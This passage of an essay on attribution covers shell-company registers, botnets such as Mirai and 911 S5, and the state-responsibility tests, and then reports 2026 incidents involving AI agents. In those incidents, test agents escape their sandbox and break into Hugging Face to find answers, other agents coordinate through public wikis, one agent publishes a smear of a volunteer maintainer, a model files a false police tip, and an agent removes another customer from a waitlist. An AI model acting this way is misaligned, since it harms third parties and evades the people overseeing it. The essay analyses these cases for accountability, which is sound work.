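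On 27 October, 21 attorneys general sued to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. They argue, among other things, that FinCEN did not properly consult the other two departments, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The plaintiffs include Delaware and Nevada, where formation agents were among the most willing in the audit study to sell untraceable companies. In June, more than two dozen Republican attorneys general from other states had asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the whole Act, arguing that regulating companies is the states' job, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

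The exemption stays in force while the October case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records. A court could later restore the reporting duty, but that would not recover evidence about companies that had since closed.

### Identity checks in the UK

The UK began checking the identities of people on its public register while the United States was shrinking its private one. Since 18 November 2025, directors of a new UK company must prove their identity before it can be formed, and new people with significant control have 14 days to do so, through a government website or an authorised agent. Existing directors and owners had deadlines spread over the following year.

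Compliance started slowly, and by the end of June 2026 only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House of their verified identity (Geary, 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). By 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). The registrar's figure of 12 million verifications counts appointments, so it includes some people more than once.

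Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the checks have led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. By May 2026, the registrar had also used separate powers, gained in March 2024, to remove 145,000 registered office addresses that it suspected companies of using without permission. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) gives that figure and warns that high compliance may reveal little about the few dishonest people on the register, because most people on it are honest.

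The scheme also has gaps that anyone setting up layers of companies could exploit. Companies House has put off checks on limited partnerships, on companies that serve as directors of other companies, and on the officers of companies that control other companies.

### What makes an entry reliable

A passport check establishes that a named person exists and is the one using the name, but not that this person owns the company. If the developer's nominee verifies under their own name, the entry for Northgate will pass the identity check and still be wrong. To catch this, someone has to test the claim of ownership, for example by finding out who put up the money or who gives the director instructions. A bank that handles the company's payments can do that better than a registrar, but it could lose a customer by doing so.

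Errors in a register are more likely to be found if the public can search it. Anyone could find the entry for "Mr Jesus Christ" on the British register and write about it, but a similar entry in FinCEN's database would have gone unnoticed unless an official happened to search for it. Public access also helps victims. The planning official could look up Larch Ltd herself in the UK, but under the original American scheme she would have had to persuade an agency to look into it.

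False or missing entries also have to carry a penalty. In September 2026, the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first three convictions over identity verification. The directors' fines ranged from £80 to £307, before costs. Those directors seem only to have been late, and larger penalties are possible, but fines this small wouldn't deter anyone who needs a shell company to move stolen money.

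The audit study suggests that firms respond to an enforcer they have reason to fear. Telling agents outside the United States about possible FATF penalties made no significant difference. When emails to American agents mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, the share that led to an offer without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

Refusing to register a company may work better than fining its directors later. Under the new UK rule, a principal who wants to hide behind a new company has to find a real person willing to prove their own identity. That person may be only a nominee, but investigators will know whom to question.

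## Botnets: tracing an attack from machine to operator to sponsor

A botnet is a group of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls together without the owners' knowledge or permission. The owners are mostly ordinary people with a home computer, a router or a security camera. When one of these devices takes part in an attack or a fraud, the trail leads first to its owner. Investigators can question a nominee director about the company they agreed to lend their name to, but the owner of an infected device is an intermediary without knowing it.

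### Why the address belongs to a victim

Internet providers give each customer's connection an IP address, a number that tells other machines where to send data. Websites can record their visitors' addresses, and a provider can often look up which customer had an address at a given time. This works well for finding ordinary visitors, but not criminals who have taken over someone else's device.

The person running a botnet sends commands to the infected devices from one or more servers. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the devices all flood a website with traffic at once until it can no longer respond. The website's owner may see thousands of addresses, nearly all belonging to victims whose devices were infected.

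Criminals can also use an infected device as a proxy. They send their traffic through the device to a shop or a bank, which sees only the device's address. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018), prosecutors wrote that criminals could use such proxies for huge advertising and credit card frauds, and that investigators would be unlikely to trace the frauds to the criminals.

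Even the victims can be hard to identify. The same motion describes what happened after the FBI took over Kelihos, a botnet that had sent spam and malicious software for a decade. Agents had enormous logs of the infected computers' activity, but the logs identified the owners only by IP address. The agents needed special software to sort the records so that each internet provider could warn its customers.

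### Machine, person and sponsor

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin points out that an investigator can attribute an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, or to the party ultimately responsible. Which of these matters depends on what the investigator wants to do. A hospital under attack needs to know which machines to block, a prosecutor needs a person to charge, and a government considering sanctions wants to know whether another government was behind the attack.

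A single investigation can trace an attack to its machines, operator and sponsor. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long spying campaign to particular servers, then linked an alias used in the campaign to a named man, and attributed the campaign to a unit of the Chinese army.

| Level | Typical evidence | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | IP addresses, malicious code on the device, traffic to a command server | The device belongs to a victim, and the server's customer may have used a false name |
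| Person | Hosting and payment records, links between aliases, seized devices, witnesses | Several people may share an alias, and clues may point to the wrong person on purpose |
| Party ultimately responsible | Intercepted messages, payments, informants, political motive | Several parties may have the same motive, and proof of support is not proof of an order |

Technical clues can mislead at every level. The Japan Times' *The Sony hacking scandal and the blame game* (2015) warns that attackers can plant false signs, such as words in a particular language in malicious code or evidence that its author worked office hours in a particular time zone. After hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, analysts first suspected North Korea because the technical evidence and political motive fitted. According to E-International Relations, the FBI had intelligence that let it attribute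 the attack to Russia with high confidence.

Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, see attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, not a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They argue that this process depends on skill, time and leadership as well as forensic evidence. They also argue that "attribution is what states make of it", because how far a government pursues the matter depends on the political stakes.

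How certain an investigator needs to be also depends on how the finding will be used. A company can block an address on a weak suspicion, since a mistake will probably do no worse than annoy a customer. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A government that publicly blames another state usually doesn't have to convince a court, so it can more easily claim more certainty than the evidence supports. A principal may therefore still have deniability in court after losing it elsewhere.

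### Mirai and the authors who gave away their code

Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a small company, ProTraf Solutions, that sold protection against DDoS attacks. When the company struggled, they started building Mirai, a botnet that could carry out such attacks, and Dalton Norman later joined them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, the botnet consisted of hijacked wireless cameras, routers, digital video recorders and similar devices.

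The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017) with Jha describes how his group scanned the internet for vulnerable devices and got in through security flaws or with login details they had no right to use. The botnet eventually included more than 300,000 devices. The group used it to attack business competitors and people they had grudges against, and demanded money from companies to stop or prevent attacks. They also rented it to other criminals. When one of those customers ordered an attack, the devices could at best lead the victim to Jha's group, which then had to identify the customer.

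The plea agreement does not explain how investigators found the three men, but Elliott Peterson, an FBI agent in Alaska, gave an account at a conference covered by TechTarget's *FBI* (2019). The group had spent part of September 2016 attacking other hackers, who were unlikely to call the police. Then they attacked the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who had written about DDoS-for-hire services, and knocked it offline for several days. Krebs moved the site to a protection service run by Google and let Google share data about the attack with the FBI. Some of the addresses in the data belonged to hijacked devices in Alaska, so Peterson's office took the case.

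The addresses led the FBI to victims and gave it a reason to investigate, but they did not identify the operators. The three had used several aliases and published a false exposé that blamed someone in Turkey. They underestimated how much investigators could learn from metadata, the records surrounding their anonymous accounts. Peterson called most of their precautions "incredible" but said they "had made the mistake of bragging to their friends". Krebs was also investigating, and in January 2017 he publicly named Jha and White as the likely authors. The guilty pleas became public that December (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017).

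By then Jha had tried to destroy evidence by securely erasing the virtual machine (a simulated computer) he had used to run Mirai. He had also posted the botnet's source code on a criminal forum. In the plea agreement he admitted that he posted it "to create plausible deniability" in case police found the code on his group's computers. If only his group had the code, possessing it would have been strong evidence that they wrote it. Once anyone could download it, Jha could claim that he had done the same. The agreement dates these acts to September and October 2017, but the year appears to be wrong, since the Justice Department's announcement puts the posting in the fall of 2016.

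Publishing Mirai's code did not protect Jha, because investigators had other evidence, but it made later attacks harder to attribute. Other criminals built their own versions, so investigators who recognised Mirai on a camera could no longer assume that Jha's group was controlling it. Peterson said that law enforcement believed other people were behind a later attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites.

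All three men pleaded guilty and cooperated. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers' Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*, a judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000. Prosecutors had asked for an 85% reduction in their sentences. Together the men had worked more than 1,000 hours for the government, which included meeting suspects in other cases and secretly recording them. In one foreign investigation, they made sure that a suspect was using a computer when police arrived for a search. Finding a suspect at the computer is useful evidence at Lin's second level because it links a specific person to the machine.

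### Renting a stranger's address from 911 S5

Mirai's creators mostly used their botnet to flood targets with the combined traffic of its machines. Yunhe Wang is accused of operating another botnet, 911 S5, and selling access to its machines' IP addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* sets out the allegations, which no court has yet tried.

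Wang allegedly distributed malware inside free programs such as MaskVPN. A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a user's traffic through another computer, so some victims may have installed the program to be harder to trace. He also paid services to bundle the malware with pirated software. Between 2014 and 2022, the infected Windows computers had more than 19 million different IP addresses.

Customers paid to use the internet through some of these addresses. To a shop or government agency, their requests seemed to come from an ordinary household, so they were less likely to raise suspicion than requests from a known criminal's server abroad. If the property developer in the invented case had used this service, the network addresses on the false posts about the planning official would have led her to strangers' homes. The risk to those strangers could be serious. WTTL's *Botnet Ring Arrest,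 Sanctions* reports that the Treasury linked addresses from 911 S5 to bomb threats across the United States in July 2022.

Wang allegedly received about $99 million from sales of the service between 2018 and July 2022. The US government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came from the compromised addresses and led to confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion. If both figures are right, criminals stole nearly $60 through this one type of fraud for every dollar Wang received from all his customers.

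A much smaller fraud first led investigators to 911 S5. Criminals in Ghana and the United States had used internet addresses it sold to place about 2,525 orders, worth $5.5 million, with stolen cards at an online shop for the US military. Although the orders appeared to come from household internet addresses, fraud checks and federal investigators stopped most of them, and the actual loss was about $254,000.

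Wang controlled the network through about 150 servers, about 76 of which he leased from US companies. American investigators could obtain those companies' records much more easily than records in a country unwilling to help. TechSpot reports that records from the botnet's network providers showed that Wang was its main administrator.

In a sanctions notice quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the Treasury alleged that dealers converted customers' virtual currency into dollars and paid it into bank accounts held by an associate, Jingping Liu. Wang allegedly used that money to buy luxury property. The Treasury also sanctioned three companies that it said he owned or controlled. The alleged scheme therefore hid customers behind hijacked computers and placed companies and another person's bank accounts between Wang and the proceeds.

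The original service closed before any arrest. Krebs identified one of the alleged operators in July 2022, and within ten days hackers had broken into 911 S5 and it had shut down, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Treasury Sanctions Creators of 911 S5 Proxy Botnet* (2024). Prosecutors say Wang then tried to rebuild it as Clourouter.io. In May 2024 Singapore police arrested him, and a four-country operation seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers, which ended the new service.

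Wang has been identified and arrested but not yet tried. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026) records that he has been in custody since his arrest, awaiting a hearing on whether Singapore should extradite him to the United States. In July 2026, more than two years after the arrest, the court dismissed his challenge to the seizure of 12 items, including two phones, a laptop and four bank cards.

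### When a state answers for hackers it supports

Mirai and 911 S5 were mainly commercial, and prosecutors did not need to look for a government behind them. In January 2024, however, the US Justice Department said it had dismantled a botnet connected with Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers who have ties to China's government. The Record reports that, according to the US government, the group hijacks home and office routers to conceal its other hacking. But "ties" could mean anything from a government salary to an occasional favour, and international law treats these very differently.

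If hackers are soldiers or intelligence officers acting in their official role, their acts are the state's own. For outsiders, the starting point is Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under this article, a state is responsible for what a person or group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. The article doesn't define control, and international courts have disagreed about how much is necessary.

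The stricter test comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had funded, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the Contras' abuses of civilians. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including arming and training the rebels.

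In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test. They had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia, because some of the charges against Duško Tadić applied only in an international war. They held that an organised military group acts for a state that has "overall control" of it. The state must fund or equip the group and help plan its general activity, but need not order each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or public approval after the event.

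Suppose a government's intelligence service pays a team of twenty hackers who have a leader and a clear chain of command. The service gives them malware and meets the leader every month to plan a campaign against a neighbouring country's energy industry. The team then picks a power company on its own, attacks it through a botnet and cuts off electricity to a city. The service learns about the attack from the news.

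Under the overall-control test, the attack is probably the state's act, because the group is organised and the service funded it, equipped it and helped plan the campaign. A lawyer for the state could argue that the test was meant for armies, but the group's structure is at least similar to an army's. Under the effective-control test, the attack is not the state's act, because the service did not direct or control this operation.

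The service would meet both tests if it had named the company, set the date and kept the power to call off the attack, and neither test if it had only sent money and software. The tests give different results in the cases in between, where a sponsor plans in general terms and leaves the details to others.

Effective control is the leading test for state responsibility. The International Court of Justice reaffirmed it in 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia, and said that the overall control test stretched a state's responsibility too far beyond its own conduct. This objection has some merit, since a government that helps to plan a campaign may not want everything its partners do. But the stricter test gives sponsors a reason to keep their instructions vague. The *Tadić* judges were worried about states that act through private groups and then disown them, and a careful intelligence service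 can do that by letting the hackers choose the target.

These tests determine only whether a state is legally responsible. A government can impose sanctions under its own laws even if neither test is met, and a prosecutor can charge the individual hackers whether or not anyone sponsored them.

### What gave the operators away

In both cases, investigators started from hijacked devices but identified the operators through other evidence. Some of that evidence would still exist if an AI agent had done the daily work of running the botnets, from finding vulnerable devices to dealing with customers.

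Money would probably still leave a trail even if an AI agent ran the botnet. An operator who earns virtual currency and wants to buy a house has to convert it first. The trail would be much thinner if the principal only wanted to cause damage, or was a government that didn't need the income.

The servers would remain too, because software has to run somewhere. Investigators who seize them might even learn more than before, since an agent may work from written instructions and its model provider may have a separate log. A cautious operator could delete the instructions, as Jha deleted his virtual machine, and avoid the provider's log by running an openly available model.

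Personal mistakes would be rarer if an AI agent ran the botnet. The agent has no reason to brag and, unless someone gives it the goal, no reason to take revenge on a journalist. The person who sets it up can still brag or reuse an email address from an old account, but would have far fewer routine dealings with customers and rivals in which to slip up.

If AI agents took over work done by people in a botnet operation, the loss of informants would hurt investigators most. Jha, White and Norman could meet other suspects, win their confidence and record them, and they hoped to avoid prison by doing so. Prosecutors cannot offer an AI agent a lighter sentence, and it may have no information about its principal beyond an account name. Three people wrote Mirai, and any of them could have testified against the others, but one person might be able to run a similar operation with agents in place of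 accomplices.

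## AI agents as intermediaries: the cases so far

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Much as in the invented case of the planning official, an agent with a blog, a loose goal and no human check published damaging claims about someone who had blocked its work, and the victim did not know who was running it.

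### An attack on a volunteer programmer

The agent used its own GitHub account to offer matplotlib a small change meant to make the program faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in any new contribution, and because he had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. The agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had posted about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

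The post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He couldn't complain to the operator because nobody had claimed the agent.

Shambaugh then asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour. Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh published the results on his blog, The Shamblog. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period.

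This is good evidence that software did the work, since no human keeps such hours. We can infer much less from it about whether a human wanted the attack. An operator could have told the agent at the start to hit back at anyone who rejected its code, or sent an order during the run, and the GitHub record would look the same.

Meanwhile, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted the error and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and could put pressure on them. He could not identify or put pressure on whoever was responsible for MJ Rathbun.

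### An anonymous confession

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes at length, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether software could contribute to open scientific programs. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside a virtual machine with its own accounts.

The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. In the planning official's case, the best evidence was a log at one model provider, but here each provider would have held only part of the record, and an investigator would have needed to find every part.

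The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The agent was assigned to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. The operator's day-to-day messages were a few words long, and when the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which was conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

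The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a plain-text file that describes the personality an OpenClaw agent should adopt. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". These lines don't mention Shambaugh or include an instruction to attack anyone.

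It isn't even clear who wrote the file. In OpenClaw's default version, the agent is invited to revise its own personality as it goes along, and the operator claimed not to know when two of the most combative lines had appeared. A court that obtained a consultant's written instructions would at least know that the client had written them, but an agent like this one may have written some of its own.

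Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without an order, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These are a victim's informed guesses, but he gave his evidence for each.

Some evidence suggests that the agent acted autonomously. It produced two long posts, full of research and factual errors, faster than a person could have, and its style was unlike the operator's rambling, badly spelt writing. It later published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll looking for attention. But there are also reasons for doubt. The operator's statement is anonymous and can't be verified, and the operator could have invented the SOUL.md file. The operator could also message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and let it run for six days after the attack. A cryptocurrency named after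 the agent appeared within a couple of hours of the story spreading and could have given someone a way to profit, though Shambaugh suspects it was the work of opportunists unconnected to the operator.

The records that could settle the matter are not public. Outsiders have the GitHub activity, the operator's statement and two copies of SOUL.md, but have not seen the messages between the operator and the agent. The copy of SOUL.md on the agent's blog lacks the last several lines of the operator's version. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account, which then became inactive.

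The operator offered an explanation when they chose to, but stayed anonymous and faced no consequences. Shambaugh found clues that narrowed down the operator's location but kept them to himself, because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, knew far more about its incident than Shambaugh did about his, but still didn't know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could reconstruct them in order. But it didn't know which model had powered the agents, or whether that model was hosted or run privately by the attacker. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

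The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

The intruder at Hugging Face was OpenAI's own software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

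OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations. On 19 July, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing at first tied this to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service, including Hugging Face login credentials. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

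The server name alone might have proved little to Hugging Face, since attackers often work through other people's machines. OpenAI could tell from the stolen credentials alone that its agents had taken something, but not that they were behind the break-in reported in the news. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

OpenAI described the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed". There are good reasons to believe this. The break-in didn't benefit OpenAI or improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had guessed wrongly how the test would be marked. OpenAI also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

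But even if nobody ordered an act, someone may have had a responsibility to stop it. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed.

### Traces on other people's websites

The Hugging Face case prompted outsiders to look for more stray agents. Sydney Von Arx and three fellow researchers found that agents working on a web-research test had been using old, barely used wikis to pass each other answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). The agents made about 13,000 edits to one German developers' wiki in a week in June. A moderator who tried to clean up found that they were making backup copies of the pages.

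Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks without disclosing it. It also reported that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Within days of the first report, researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

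Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues then spent 48 hours following the agents' public traces for the security firm Asymmetric Security (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026). The agents were active from March to September, including on Australian government sites. They seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as looking up prescription statistics, and tried to get round the limits of their test environment when they could not find the data.

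Majid and colleagues found that the agents had reached unfinished test versions of several websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. As far as the investigators knew, the data there was already public. They also found signs of probing at other organisations, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Mayo Clinic. In some places the agents had tried to find files not meant for the public, but the investigators saw no proof that those attempts succeeded.

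They could not rule it out either. Some of the agents' methods left records that had been erased or were inaccessible by the time anyone looked, and an administrator had deleted at least one of the wiki pages. Outsiders could show that agents had been there and roughly what they were after. The natural place to look for the rest is OpenAI's own records, but a company in that position has obvious reasons not to disclose everything.

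### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, while OpenAI's agents were still loose in its research systems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public.

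The tip's sender claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank. The website marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it, so the tip probably did no harm to the investigation. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

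Without that call, the police could hardly have traced the tip. They also had no reason to try, because anonymous witnesses sometimes make things up and nothing in the form suggested that this witness was software. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have gone looking for a suspect who did not exist.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call, sorted such incidents into four kinds, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company judged that their real-world impact was minimal. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it is hard for anyone else to check that judgement.

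Victims had missed earlier incidents too. CyberScoop reports that when Anthropic told three organisations that its models had broken into their systems during security tests, two had not noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet after they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. An outside partner had built the tests, so responsibility was spread over more than one organisation.

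Headlines about such cases usually name the company that made the model, which may not be the operator. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents created fake online identities and took potentially harmful action against real people during security tests of both companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was running those tests, so the operator in the usual sense was the British government.

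### One hacker and twelve agents

Unlike the laboratories, the person behind a hacking operation called BOSSAI set out to hurt people. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security firm Acronis, describes a lone operator based in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included banks, universities and government emergency services. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services, and the theft of medical data.

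Mirai had three authors, any of whom could have informed on the others. The BOSSAI operator divided similar work among pieces of software instead, so that work involved no accomplices who could go to the police.

Commercial AI models were willing to set up the operation's infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses in other people's systems, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. That is a much better record than GPT-4's in the die-roll experiments, though breaking into a hospital's computers is more obviously wrong than misreporting a die roll. The operator then switched to openly available models that someone had altered to remove their refusals, and ran them locally. These worked less well and made more mistakes, but they left no record with any model provider.

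The operator had told the agents not to ask questions, so they decided much of what to do themselves. At one point they skipped a Honduran military base because they had classed it as outside their task. That decision spared a potential victim, but the same autonomy could have led the agents to target a hospital that the operator had never thought of.

Acronis could not tell whether the operator worked for anyone else. Its best guess was that the operator aimed to break into as many organisations as possible and make money from it. If there was a sponsor, two intermediaries stood between them and the victims: the operator and the AI agent.

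### Compared with a human intermediary

Victims have struggled to find out who was behind an agent without outside help, and have found it even harder to learn what that person had asked it to do.

| Case | Operator | Did anyone ask for the harm? | How outsiders learned who the operator was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | An unnamed person | Probably not | They haven't; the operator spoke anonymously |
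| Hugging Face | OpenAI | No | The two companies compared evidence |
| Wikis and government sites | OpenAI | Apparently not | Independent researchers followed public traces |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic | No | Anthropic told the police |
| BOSSAI | One person in Taiwan | Yes | A security firm investigated the operation |

A principal can give an AI agent a goal without saying how to reach it and get a result, as the developer did in the invented case. Consultants accept vague goals too, but they share most people's sense of what is out of bounds. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer and could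 not undo the removal, according to ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency. A human assistant would have known that removing the customer was wrong. The man could truthfully say that he had asked only for a place in a class.

An AI agent's account of its own past is also unreliable evidence. While people were still arguing about MJ Rathbun, the agent posted a comment saying that its operator had told it to stop arguing with programmers, and also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice. The two claims contradict each other, and Shambaugh sensibly put little weight on either. When a human employee contradicts himself, a lawyer can cross-examine him and a court can punish him for lying, whereas an agent's account is just text generated from whatever files the operator has left in place.

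The same comment argued on the operator's behalf that a boss can retrain or dismiss a bad employee, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. In fact, the operator has more control than the boss. An operator can rewrite an agent's instructions, take away its accounts or switch it off at any hour, without notice or severance pay.

A principal can also easily run many agents at once. Shambaugh points out that one malicious person could once ruin a few lives at a time, but someone with a hundred agents could target thousands of people. A principal who needed a hundred human helpers would have to find and pay them, and trust them all to keep quiet.

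A human intermediary usually knows most of what happened, and a court can make them testify about it. In the case of the AI agent MJ Rathbun, only the operator could have pieced together what happened, because each model provider saw only part of the agent's work and GitHub saw only the results.

Incidents involving AI agents are easier to investigate in one respect, because the agents leave detailed records. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents that nobody had reported. No employer could search its staff's memories that way. OpenAI could also read the working notes that its models generated between actions. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its notes that the plan was "arguably unauthorized", and another wrote that it should not do real harm to outside systems. The second agent stopped until another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board. Prosecutors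 rarely get such frank evidence from human suspects, though the notes may not fully reflect what drives a model's behaviour.

Most of these records belong to the operator, who also has the most to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what they found, though not always quickly, but they are large companies with security teams, reputations and regulators to worry about. An anonymous person with a virtual machine has none of those reasons to disclose anything.

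### "The agent did it"

After the Hugging Face break-in, an expert quoted by Scimex (2026), an Australian science news service, warned that institutions must not use "the AI went rogue" to shift responsibility. But AI agents do sometimes act without orders. The post about Shambaugh would have looked the same to him whether the agent wrote it unprompted, on instructions, or with the operator's approval, and the same is true of the tip to the Philadelphia police.

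Several kinds of evidence can help tell these apart, some much better than others. Timing and writing style show that software produced something, but that is usually not in dispute. Motive is more useful. It is hard to see why OpenAI would order its models to steal the answers to its own test from a business partner. But in the invented case, the developer gains directly if the official loses her job, so a claim that the agent acted alone deserves more suspicion.

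The full set of instructions and messages would be even better. But an operator who releases only part of it, as MJ Rathbun's did, chooses what others can see. Outsiders also can't tell whether a published SOUL.md file is the one the agent used, since an operator could write a different one in a few minutes.

An operator's response after learning what its agent did is also informative, and easier to establish. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the alert on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. MJ Rathbun's operator learned that the agent had publicly attacked someone, advised it to be more professional, and left both the agent and the post online. Even if the operator had no part in writing the attack, leaving it up was the operator's decision.

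An alibi can also be true about one act but misleading about the rest of what someone did. The BOSSAI operator could honestly deny having picked a particular university as a target, because an agent chose it, but the operator had built a system for breaking into organisations and told it not to ask questions. A government that lets hired hackers choose their own targets is in much the same position. Whether someone left such details open is a separate question from how far the law should hold them responsible for the details.

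A person can do something themselves and then blame it on an AI agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that a lot of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents, clearly came from people. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that put the human share at 54%. Most of those people were probably having fun, but anyone can write a smear by hand, post it from an account with a robot's name, and later blame a badly configured agent.

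None of these cases shows a principal who chose an AI agent mainly to avoid blame. The laboratories were running tests, and the BOSSAI operator seems to have wanted cheap labour. MJ Rathbun's operator comes closest, because they split the work between model providers and never gave a name, but they may have wanted only to protect their privacy. The lack of a clear case is weak evidence that such laundering is rare, because these cases came to light when an operator confessed, a company searched its own logs, or someone left an unusual amount of evidence. If a principal ordered a smear through an agent and nobody traced it, the victim would see an anonymous post and have no reason to suspect an agent, let alone a paying client.

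## Who is at fault when nobody gave the order

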